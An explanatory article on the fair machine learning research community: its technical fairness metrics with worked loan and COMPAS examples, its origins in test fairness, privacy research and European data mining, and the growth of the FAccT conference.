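# The fairness-in-AI research community: how it formed, who belongs to it, and how its demands meet laboratory practice

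## What fair-AI research is and what sociologists ask about it

Fair AI, also called fair machine learning, FairML or algorithmic fairness, is the field of research on how to define, measure and reduce unfair treatment of people by AI systems. Its researchers study software used to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital treatment, and in recent years they have also studied large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The field grew out of computer science. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists work on the same problems, but often openly disagree with how computer scientists pose them. Sociologists have lately begun to study the field itself, much as earlier sociologists studied cancer laboratories in the 1980s. Understanding their questions requires some knowledge of the technical problem.

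### How a trained model comes to treat groups unequally

A lender that uses machine learning starts with records of past borrowers. Each record holds what the lender knew at the time, such as income and credit history, and whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect this information to repayment. The resulting model scores each new applicant, and the lender approves those who score above a threshold. Approvals can differ by race or sex even if no one writes a rule about either.

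For decades developers judged such models mainly by accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, but this average can hide how a model treats particular groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that maximises a lender's profit while refusing creditworthy applicants from minorities. The model does this because its training data carry traces of redlining, the old American practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, usually those where Black people lived.

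Leaving race or sex out of the records does not solve this. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain why in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*. When they wrote, visiting Pinterest had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue is little help in guessing a person's sex, but a model that combines the many clues in a browsing history can infer it quite accurately. If sex helps to predict the outcome, a model trained without it picks up the same information from the remaining columns and behaves much like a model trained with it.

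Uneven data cause a different problem. A company that has hired mostly from one group has more examples of that group to learn from, so its model may make fewer mistakes about that group. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi (2024) note in *Making Algorithms Fair*, a chapter in the collection *Algorithmic Regimes*, that an unbiased computation can still discriminate if the data misrepresent people who are already disadvantaged.

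Someone must also decide what the model should predict, and even an outcome like "default" needs a definition. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan analyse US Federal Reserve data with scores and outcomes for 174,047 people. In that data, a borrower counted as a bad performer after falling 90 days late on a single account, or after a public-record entry or a new account with a collection agency. If the recorded outcome reflects earlier injustice, an accurate model will reproduce that injustice.

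### Fairness metrics and a loan example

A fairness metric is a formula that compares how a model treats groups or individuals. Individual metrics measure whether similar people get similar decisions. For a group metric, the researcher divides people by a characteristic such as race or sex, calculates the same statistic for each group and looks at the difference. Researchers have proposed dozens of group metrics, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) likewise treats most group metrics as equivalent to one of the three.

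Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 50 people in Group A and 20 in Group B would repay. A model approves most of the people who would repay and a minority of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Approvals among repayers | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Approvals among non-repayers | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
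| Approvals among all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Repayers among the approved | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Independence holds when the decision is statistically unrelated to group membership. For a loan, that means an equal approval rate in every group. The model fails this test because it approves 50% of one group and 32% of the other. A researcher can report the failure as a gap of 18 percentage points or as a ratio of 0.64, which is below the 0.8 minimum that some institutions use under the "80% rule". People who favour independence often hold that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance. But equal rates don't guarantee anything about who is accepted within each group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The people it hires carelessly then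 perform badly, which gives their whole group a poor record.

Separation compares people with the same outcome. Among those who would repay, the chance of approval should be the same in every group, and likewise among those who would not. The model meets this criterion exactly, because in both groups it refuses 20% of the people who would repay and approves 20% of those who would not. Supporters of separation argue that it draws attention to who is harmed by the model's mistakes. Critics answer that it treats the recorded outcome as a measure of merit, even though discrimination may have shaped the record.

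Sufficiency requires that, among people with the same decision or the same score, an equal share repay in every group. The model fails this test too. Of the applicants it approves, 80% repay in Group A and 50% in Group B. Of those it refuses, 20% would have repaid in Group A and about 6% in Group B. Approval is therefore much weaker evidence that a Group B applicant will repay. Ordinary training often brings a score close to sufficiency, so Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan doubt that requiring sufficiency would change current practice much.

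The mismatch follows from arithmetic. If a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of the rest, the share of approved applicants who repay is 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), where p is the base rate, the share of the group that would repay. This is 80% when p is 0.5 and 50% when p is 0.2. When base rates differ between groups, any model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment better than guesswork, but not perfectly, can satisfy at most one of the three criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes that a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency.

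In the lending example, meeting one fairness criterion means failing another. To approve half of Group B, the lender must approve at least 30 people who will not repay, because only 20 will. If the lender instead wants approved applicants in Group B to repay as often as those in Group A, and keeps the same 16 repayers, it can approve only 4 of the 80 non-repayers. It then wrongly approves 5% of non-repayers in Group B, compared with 20% in Group A. Similar conflicts appear in real data. When Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan set thresholds on the Federal Reserve scores to give four racial groups equal approval rates, the false positive rate (approvals among people who went on to perform badly) was more than three times as high for the Black group as for the Asian group. A conflict of this kind lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

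The measurements themselves are also less certain than they appear in the table. Group B contains only 20 repayers, so refusing one more of them would raise its error rate by five percentage points. Ferrara objects to the common practice of comparing one number with a fixed limit, because this often flags noise in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. He proposes replacing the fixed limit with statistical tests that account for group size.

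However, these tests cannot explain why a gap exists. The metrics in all three families use only the group, the decision or score, and the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan concede that nobody can tell from these whether a difference in approvals comes from a spiteful lender or from a social inequality that put one group ahead before anyone applied.

### Two kinds of fairness research

In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) distinguish two research paradigms. Computer-science research on fairness develops metrics, proofs about those metrics, and procedures that change the training data, the training itself or the decision threshold. Research they call "socially-oriented and interdisciplinary" brings in social scientists, ethicists, regulators, advocacy groups and the people whom AI systems affect.

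With the loan model, for example, a computer scientist might look for thresholds that equalise error rates at the smallest loss of profit. A socially oriented researcher is more likely to ask why so few people in Group B can repay, whether an applicant can contest a refusal, or who decided that being 90 days late should count as failure.

Fahimi and colleagues say that a computer scientist "aligns" with socially oriented research by taking up its topics, collaborating with the people it involves, or publishing where it appears. Any one of these is enough, which makes the definition broad. A largely mathematical paper could qualify just by appearing at a venue such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's main conference.

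They also grant that the boundary is not clear-cut. The textbook's introductory page, *About the book*, lists "conflicts between disciplinary perspectives" among the effects of the field's rapid emergence, but individual researchers do not always stay within one discipline. Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook, now argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. He calls writing the textbook a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment", and he wants researchers to study the whole organisation that uses an algorithm, with the methods of empirical social science.

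Some papers cross disciplines too. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review that labelled authors by their expertise, found many papers with at least one author who listed both computer science and law. It left those papers out when it compared purely legal work with purely computational work, which may make the disciplines look further apart than they are. Some neighbouring communities do share few authors. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) found 538 scholars who had published on equity at venues for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and 311 who had done so at fairness venues, but only six who had done both.

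### What a sociologist of science asks, and with what evidence

A sociologist of science looks at a field as people at work, with salaries, careers and reputations at stake, and asks questions that apply to any profession: who founded it, who gets admitted, what kind of work is rewarded, and what its members do all day. This research is part of science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology. Fahimi and colleagues apply it to the gap between the two paradigms, which they attribute partly to how researchers have to organise their work, as well as to a clash of ideas.

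The answers may also matter for the metrics. Whoever designs a metric chooses which groups to compare and which outcome counts, and researchers in medicine or hiring may later adopt the metric as it is. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Whose fairness?*, drawing on a count of 692 publications by 2,502 authors, in which the United States accounts for 48.7% of first-authored papers. The count shows that first authorship is concentrated in the United States, but it cannot test the plausible inference that researchers elsewhere would have defined fairness differently.

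Counting the community's members also requires deciding who belongs. Narayanan includes civil rights groups, journalists, progressive lawmakers, auditors and diversity consultants in the American fairness community, alongside scholars from several disciplines. Most of those people write no research papers, so they are missing from counts of authors, both by Shrestha and colleagues and in the earlier *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (Tao and Varshney, 2021). The literature reviews, which rely on close readings of papers, are limited in a similar way. They can show what researchers published and how they framed it, but they miss projects that ran out of money before producing a paper.

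Interviews can reveal some of what the published record omits. Fahimi and colleagues wrote to twenty people in the directory of a project network and in 2022 interviewed ten of them, for an hour to an hour and a half each. All ten were established computer scientists in Europe who had led at least one research project, and eight were men. Most also collaborated in the EU-funded project on fair AI within which the study was carried out. The interviews can show how senior researchers experience their work, but not how common those experiences are, and Fahimi and colleagues warn that people in interviews tend to rationalise after the fact.

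The usual corrective is ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods among the people under study and records what they do. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi were the two social scientists inside a European training project with 15 doctoral posts. They drew on field notes, interviews and written replies from 14 of the students. Pandemic rules kept the participants from meeting in person for the first year and a half, so the two had to observe remotely during that time. The students knew they were being observed by social scientists, and Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi suspect that some of the frustration in the replies reflected what students thought social scientists would want to hear.

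Surveys put fixed questions to many people and could establish how widespread an experience is, though in less detail. Fahimi and colleagues recommend them for reaching a larger and more diverse group than the ten people in their own study. Surveys are needed all the more because Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi co-wrote both the interview study and the ethnography, so agreement between the two counts for less than it would if separate teams had produced them.

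## How the field formed

Accounts of when research on fairness in AI began differ by several decades. The French sociologist Bilel Benbouzid (2022), in *L'équité dans la machine*, traces it to research on privacy and to three women, Helen Nissenbaum, Cynthia Dwork and Latanya Sweeney. But a group in Pisa published on discrimination in data mining in 2008, three years before Dwork and her co-authors posted their paper on fairness, and American testing experts had developed versions of all three families of group metrics by 1976. People interested in the problem had no regular meeting place until 2014, when the first in a series of workshops was held in Montreal.

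### Test fairness, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by employers with 15 or more workers and by institutions that take federal money, including universities. Many of these employers and institutions used standardised tests to choose people, and critics asked whether the tests discriminated in ways the new law prohibited. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes the research that followed.

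T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. By her definition, a test is biased if a college that uses one formula to predict every applicant's grades from their scores gets predictions that are consistently too low or too high for one group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three schools and found little sign of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

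Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He thought the institution could set different pass marks for different groups, so that it selects people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. The loan model in the previous section fails this requirement. It approves 50 people in Group A, where 50 would repay, but 32 in Group B, where only 20 would. By Thorndike's measure the model favours Group B, even though Group B has the lower approval rate.

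In the same year, Darlington rewrote the competing definitions as correlations, which made them easy to compare. Suppose that later success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. The scores on a fair test would then have a correlation with group membership of 0.4 under Cleary's definition, 0.2 under Thorndike's, 0.1 under a definition close to separation, and zero under one close to independence. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or group membership is uncorrelated with success.

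In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that, among applicants who would succeed, institutions should select the same share from every group. In March 1976, the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness, in which Petersen and Novick set out the full forms of separation and sufficiency. Moritz Hardt and colleagues published the same criterion as Cole's for machine learning in 2016, under the name "equality of opportunity".

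After that issue, research on quantitative definitions seems to have stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell think this happened because the field had produced many definitions and no way to choose among them. Several of its leading researchers had concluded that the choice depended on values, which could not be derived from statistics. Cole wrote in 2001 that the profession and the public often disagreed about fairness. Test designers do still check individual questions for bias, by testing whether people of equal ability from different groups are equally likely to answer correctly. Another practice was to rank job applicants within their own ethnic group, which the US Employment Service began doing in 1981 without public debate and Congress banned in 1991.

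Hutchinson and Mitchell date the start of comparable work in machine learning to 2011, and found that later researchers had largely overlooked what the testing experts learned. The testing literature is therefore more useful for understanding how such a field can end than for explaining how fairness research in machine learning began.

### Privacy as a model

According to Benbouzid, the connection to privacy arose because privacy research already had the right mix of people. Philosophers had analysed what privacy is and why it matters, computer scientists had tried to express it mathematically, and the two groups were in regular contact. Fairness posed the same kind of problem, and some of the same people took it up.

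In 1996 Nissenbaum, a philosopher, and Batya Friedman, a specialist in building moral values into the design of technology, published a paper that distinguished three sources of bias in computer systems. Bias can come from the people who commission or design a system, from designers turning qualities into numbers or informal judgements into rules, or from changes in the world after the system is finished. According to Benbouzid, researchers regard the two women as the first to treat bias in computing as a question of values. Nissenbaum also helped to develop free software such as TrackMeNot, which protects people against profiling based on their web searches, so her philosophy had a practical side that engineers could recognise.

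Sweeney, a computer scientist, had developed important algorithms for anonymizing personal data. In 2013 she was among the first to expose discrimination in online advertising, which she connected to structural racism. Benbouzid credits her with bringing political commitment to the field.

Dwork brought mathematical rigour and a high reputation among computer scientists, which Benbouzid thinks helped make fairness a recognised research specialism. She and her colleagues had introduced differential privacy in 2006. It requires that a query to a database return almost the same distribution of answers whether or not any one person's record is included. This definition turned part of the vague moral idea of privacy into a condition that researchers can prove an algorithm meets.

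Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, carried the approach over to fairness. Their rule is that similar people should have similar chances:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is a number for how different they are with respect to the task. M(x) and M(y) are their chances of each outcome, and D measures the gap between those chances, which can be no larger than d(x, y). If two loan applicants differ by 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. Within this limit the lender can use whatever rule minimises its losses, which standard optimisation methods will find. If x and y are databases instead of people, and d depends on how many records they differ by, the same inequality defines differential privacy.

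Dwork and colleagues' framework relies on a distance d to measure how similar two people are, but the mathematics does not determine what d should be. They concede that justifying d is one of the most challenging parts of the framework. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they cited the philosopher John Rawls for the idea that it should be public and open to discussion. In their acknowledgements, they thank a colleague, Micah Altman, for pointing them to key works in philosophy and economics.

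Their main example also shows how close the two subjects were. It came from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about an online tracking company that sorted web visitors into 66 groups, which Capital One used to decide which credit cards to show people. The tracking intruded on people's privacy and could also steer members of minorities towards worse offers.

### Data mining in Pisa and Eindhoven

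Benbouzid's account of the field's origins leaves out an earlier European line of work. Three computer scientists at the University of Pisa asked how data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets, could reveal or conceal discrimination. Their paper, *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008), showed formally that deleting race from the records is not enough to prevent discrimination.

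*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, an extended version of that paper by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives an example. If lenders put 25% of people in New York City in a bad credit class, but 75% of Black people there, the rate for Black people is three times the general rate. An analyst can set a limit above which such a ratio counts as discrimination.

Records often don't include race, but an auditor can still detect redlining by combining them with census data. Suppose 95% of the people in one neighbourhood are in the bad class, and the census shows that 80% of its residents are Black. Of every 100 residents, only five are outside the bad class. Even if all five are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents are in it, which is about 94%, or more than 3.7 times the city's rate.

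Ruggieri and colleagues compare this inference to a known privacy threat, in which someone combines an anonymised dataset with outside information to identify the people in it. They cite Sweeney's research on this threat, and credit a 2003 tutorial on privacy in data mining with an early warning that a model could learn to discriminate by race in home loans. Benbouzid's argument about privacy therefore fits Pisa quite well, even though his list of pioneers includes no one who worked there.

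In Eindhoven, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders worked on ways to train models that would not repeat the discrimination in their training data. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011), they measure discrimination as a departure from independence. In their example of ten job applicants, the employer accepts four of five men and two of five women, a difference of 40 percentage points.

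They then alter the training data. One way, called "massaging", is to change some of the recorded decisions. If the researcher relabels one rejected woman as accepted and one accepted man as rejected, both groups have three acceptances out of five. Another, called "reweighing", keeps the decisions but changes how much each record counts. The researcher could give each accepted woman a weight of 1.5, each rejected woman 2/3, each accepted man 0.75 and the rejected man 2, which makes the weighted acceptance rate 60% for both sexes. An ordinary learning algorithm can use the altered data, though the resulting model is usually somewhat less accurate.

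Kamiran and Calders argued that the law sometimes requires this loss. They cited a March 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men from December 2012, even though men have more accidents.

Lawyers worked with computer scientists on this European research from an early stage. *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011), published in October 2011, set out a plan for future research. Its twelve signatories included several legal scholars. They called privacy and discrimination "two sides of the same coin" because a company can violate people's privacy when it extracts patterns from their data, and can discriminate when it acts on those patterns. Their ten research questions start with how to measure unfairness, and include what would motivate companies to use fair methods, how authorities could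 check a claim that software is fair, and what remedies citizens should have. Socially oriented researchers still ask questions like these.

The European and American groups seem to have had little contact. Dwork and colleagues dated a version of their paper 30 November 2011, a month after the European statement, and cited no work from Pisa or Eindhoven. They did thank Tal Zarsky, a law professor at Haifa who had signed the statement.

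### How a dataset and a metric won over computer scientists

Early contributors remember their peers as uninterested. In the interviews by Fahimi and colleagues, a scientist at a German laboratory recalled searching the web for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair for analytics. An Italian professor said that computer scientists then cared mainly about whether a method could handle more data or run faster. A Dutch professor described trying for several years to convince colleagues in machine learning that fairness mattered. Fahimi and colleagues place this period mostly before 2015.

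The job-fair story may reflect differences in vocabulary as much as neglect. The Pisa group was using the phrase "discrimination-aware data mining" by 2008, and a search for other terms could easily have missed its work. Researchers in different countries certainly overlooked one another. The American data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who blogs as mathbabe, wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was paying attention to them as far as she knew. The European research plan and the paper by Dwork and colleagues both date from 2011.

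The early contributors told Fahimi and colleagues that they improvised their first experiments, training a model on a biased dataset and showing the results to their own colleagues. One professor remembered a dataset in which researchers had found subgroups that suffered discrimination. A dataset was persuasive because a sceptical colleague could run the same algorithm on it and find the same gap between groups, without first agreeing on a theory of justice.

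Kamiran and Calders then turned the gap into a problem that computer scientists knew how to work on by defining discrimination as a difference between two rates. Researchers could compete to reduce that difference while losing as little accuracy as possible. The formula also applied where there was no injustice. In one of Kamiran and Calders's examples, researchers survey patients at different hospitals, and one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. A model trained on the answers might wrongly predict that patients in Eindhoven are especially anxious. Here the "sensitive attribute" is the interviewer, and the method that removes discrimination against women removes an error in the data. Researchers with no interest in discrimination could therefore see a use for the method too.

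Fahimi and colleagues also conclude that a focus on datasets and on computational questions such as accuracy helped win over a dismissive community. The Dutch professor told them that the early rejection "does not hurt anymore". By the time they wrote, one interviewee's first fairness paper had more than 1,000 citations, and an early paper by another had more than 4,000.

The interviews record the memories of people whose work succeeded, so they would have missed anyone who gave up on fairness after a few rejections. Events outside computer science probably also helped the field form. Benbouzid credits the dispute over COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica set off in 2016, with making group fairness a leading research topic. The interviews are not enough to separate the effect of that publicity from the effect of the early papers.

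Lawyers and practitioners were slower to accept the methods. Ruggieri and Turini (2016) wrote in *A KDD process for discrimination discovery* that these groups would accept them only if computer scientists produced case studies, refined their techniques and settled on a standard procedure.

### From a workshop to an ACM conference

On 12 December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, or FAT/ML, in Montreal. It was part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. NIPS's announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), cited a warning of "societal harms beyond damages to privacy" from a review that President Obama had ordered that year. O'Neil reported that people from law, computer science and policy attended.

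FAT/ML became an annual event, and other researchers started similar workshops on recommender systems, language processing and the web, including the *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web* (2017) in Perth. In February 2018, several of these communities came together at New York University's law school for the first FAT\* conference. The asterisk is a programmer's wildcard, a symbol that can stand for anything. Benthall (2018) explains in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that it signalled a wider scope than that of the earlier workshops, whose names ended in ML or Rec.

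According to its press release on the ACM FAccT website, the conference had 17 peer-reviewed papers and expected more than 450 people. The two keynote speakers were Sweeney and Deborah Hellman, a law professor. The committee gave two best-paper awards. The award for a technical contribution went to an analysis of how much accuracy a fair classifier must give up. The award for technical work "with an interdisciplinary lens" went to a case study of software that helps to screen calls to a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. The workshops continued, and FAT/ML (2018) announced a fifth edition for Stockholm that July.

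Published accounts disagree about when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, became involved. Fahimi and colleagues describe the 2018 conference as ACM-sponsored, and Benbouzid also says it became an ACM conference that year. The conference's own historical note gives 2019, and documents from the time support that date. The 2018 press release lists the funders, including the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook, but not ACM. That year's papers appeared in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, not with ACM (PMLR, *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*, 2018).

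The confusion probably arose because in 2018 the organisers advertised the next conference, held in Atlanta in early 2019. Their call for papers, SIGCIS's *CFP* (2018), already had ACM in its title and promised publication in the ACM Digital Library. The conference took its present name, ACM FAccT, immediately after the 2020 meeting.

The organisers also tried to make room for other disciplines. For 2019 they added a track for law, policy and humanistic criticism. ACM FAT* (2020), held in Barcelona, had separate selection committees for computer science, for the social sciences and humanities, and for law, so that specialists could judge work in their own area.

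By 2024 researchers could choose among many venues, and Fahimi and colleagues see this choice as reflecting the division between their two paradigms. They name three conferences that welcome socially oriented work: FAccT itself, AIES, which covers AI, ethics and society, and EAAMO, which covers equity and access in the design of algorithms. The Symposium on the Foundations of Responsible Computing seeks mathematically rigorous research on problems that matter to society. General machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML now accept computational papers on fairness, so a computer scientist can build a career in fairness research without submitting to FAccT. Some traditional computer-science conferences have also opened tracks for research carried out with civil society groups.

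### Is fair AI becoming a discipline?

Fahimi and colleagues place fair AI at an "intermediate stage of disciplinary evolvement", a phrase they take from the sociology of science. They mean that researchers are still arguing over the field's direction as socially oriented work becomes more important. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues, who belong to the FAccT community, likewise counted the field among "young fields of scholarship". Neither description includes a test of maturity, but a mature discipline usually has regular conferences, trains its own students, hires them into its own departments and broadly agrees on what good work is.

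The main conference now looks permanent. It met in 2025 and 2026, and the organisers have issued a call for papers for 2027. The 2026 meeting was in Montreal, the city of the first workshop. The conference also has a steering committee, governing documents and a doctoral colloquium where students present their research.

There is less sign of a separate profession. Fahimi and colleagues' interviewees published 450 conference and workshop papers between 2009 and 2023, most of them at computer-science venues. IViR, the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, listed even FAccT's 2026 meeting as "a computer science conference with a cross-disciplinary focus".

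"Intermediate" therefore describes the field in 2026 fairly well, but the word also implies that a discipline will follow. Fair AI could just as well remain a subject that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists work on together while keeping their own departments and standards. It could also break up, as research on definitions of test fairness did within a year or so of filling a journal issue. That research lasted about ten years, while fairness research in machine learning has already lasted fifteen, if it began in 2011.

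## How disputes over measurement shaped the field

Benbouzid arranges group, individual and causal fairness metrics in a sequence, whereas literature reviews usually present them as rivals. In his account, researchers moved from one approach to the next through a series of controversies, and each move left more to human interpretation and less to computation. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists gained influence because the choices left to people fell within their subjects. FAccT, the conference at the centre of his account, published an English version in 2023, which Fahimi and colleagues cite.

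### From bias as error to bias as injustice

Benbouzid starts from metrological realism, a term from the sociology of statistics. It is the view that a statistic measures something that exists whether or not anyone measures it, like the height of a mountain. For a realist, bias is a systematic error that pulls the result away from the truth. Machine-learning researchers even call the recorded outcomes they check a model against the "ground truth". They can reduce this kind of bias without a political opinion, by using better data or a better procedure.

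The realist view is harder to defend when the data come from an unequal society. Benbouzid's example is PredPol, a company whose software predicted where crimes would occur so that police could plan their patrols. Its developers acknowledged that crime data depend on dealings between the police, the public and offenders. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they record more offences there, the model's predictions lead to more patrols in the same place, and the new records seem to confirm the predictions. More careful record-keeping would not break this loop, because every recorded arrest may already be accurate. Breaking it requires someone to decide how police attention should be distributed.

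Benbouzid concludes that bias has become a question of social justice for fairness researchers. A designer who leaves an inequality in place is making a choice, as is one who tries to correct it. He thinks measurement still has a point. The researchers he describes insist on reliable calculation, and many hope that algorithms will make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions.

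### ProPublica against Northpointe

The first controversy in his sequence concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where judges could consult the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists compared the scores with arrests over the following two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted any score above 4, the top of the "low" band, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

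| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

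ProPublica objected to the errors in COMPAS's risk ratings. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with higher-risk ratings were arrested again at roughly the same rate.

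Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica without giving up its own defence. Suppose COMPAS had still flagged the 1,369 Black defendants who were later arrested, but had wrongly flagged only 23% of those who were not, the same rate as for white defendants. It would then have wrongly flagged 421 Black defendants instead of 805. About 76% of flagged Black defendants would have been arrested again, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants, so Northpointe could no longer have said that the rating meant the same thing for both groups.

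In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that risk scores face the same conflict as the yes-or-no decisions in the loan example. A score can come close to satisfying both sides only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The proof applies whether a judge or a computer produces the scores. Kleinberg and his co-authors declined to recommend which demand should give way. Benbouzid sees a conflict of values between equal chances for defendants and an engineer's concern for a model that works well.

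The figures also depend on what counts as reoffending and which scores count as high risk. ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, apart from traffic tickets and some minor violations, so people who reoffended without being arrested were counted as not reoffending. When the journalists flagged only defendants with "high" scores, rather than "medium" or "high" ones, the ratio between the two false positive rates rose from about two to about three. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a cutoff date wrongly, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had built its case, but it did affect the predictive values that Northpointe preferred.

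Lawyers and civil rights groups soon joined the argument. Hamilton, who has degrees in law and criminology, treated the two sides in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) as powerful parties competing to shape public understanding, one with a large audience and the other with scientific prestige. Both had used only a few of the available fairness measures, so she calculated several more from the same data. She reported that over 100 legal, watchdog and minority-rights organisations had signed a statement of concern about such tools.

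### Equality of opportunity and the subgroup problem

The next criterion in Benbouzid's sequence comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro argued against demographic parity, another name for independence. They repeated the familiar complaint that equal approval rates allow careless selection in one group, and also objected that the rule excludes even a perfect prediction when repayment rates differ between groups.

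"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tested how much fairness rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The hypothetical lender makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for everyone brought in 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equality of opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity. The paper also argued that equality of opportunity gives lenders a reason to collect better data, because they lose money when a score works badly for a minority.

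Benbouzid reads this as a political position as well as a mathematical one, because it sides with equal opportunity against equal outcomes in an old philosophical debate. The paper supports him only in part. It proposes a criterion that anyone could calculate from groups, decisions and outcomes, without looking at the information behind a score, partly to avoid "subjective interpretation".

But they also proved that such a criterion has limits, using two scenarios. In one, the best available score uses a person's race directly to predict repayment. In the other, it uses only wealth, which determines repayment and is correlated with race. Many people would call the first score racial profiling and find the second easier to defend. Yet race, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based only on those three things can tell the scenarios apart. From this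 result, Hardt and colleagues concluded that nobody can resolve concerns about fairness "without substantial domain-specific investigation".

Any group metric can also miss unfair treatment of subgroups. Benbouzid calls this "fairness gerrymandering", a term taken from the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, by analogy with redrawing electoral districts to favour a party. A lender might approve every younger woman and every older man but refuse all older women and younger men. If the four groups are equal in size, half of each sex and half of each age group get loans, so checking approval rates by sex or by age alone would not reveal the disparity.

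Checking combinations of characteristics solves this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six yes-or-no characteristics produce 64 groups, many of which will contain too few people for a reliable comparison. Benbouzid calls the logic of checking combinations "intersectional", borrowing from the feminist study of how forms of disadvantage combine. Social theory therefore came to influence which groups an auditor should compare.

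### Similar people and counterfactual people

If an auditor keeps dividing groups, each group will eventually contain one person. Benbouzid places individual fairness at this point. Under this rule, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, similar people should have similar chances. The objection to the rule concerns how similarity is measured. In a passage that Benbouzid quotes, Dwork and her co-authors say that if the true measure is unavailable, a lender could use the best approximation that society agrees on.

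Agreement on the measure would be hard to reach, and it has to cover every pair of people, which means 499,500 pairs for a thousand loan applicants. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that choosing the measure could require "sociologists, legal scholars, and specialists with domain expertise". The paper aims for a weaker guarantee that is still useful when these people have judged only a sample of the pairs.

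Counterfactual fairness also avoids specifying similarity directly, by basing the comparison on causes. Benbouzid credits the idea to a team at the Alan Turing Institute in London, led by Matt Kusner. Under this definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group.

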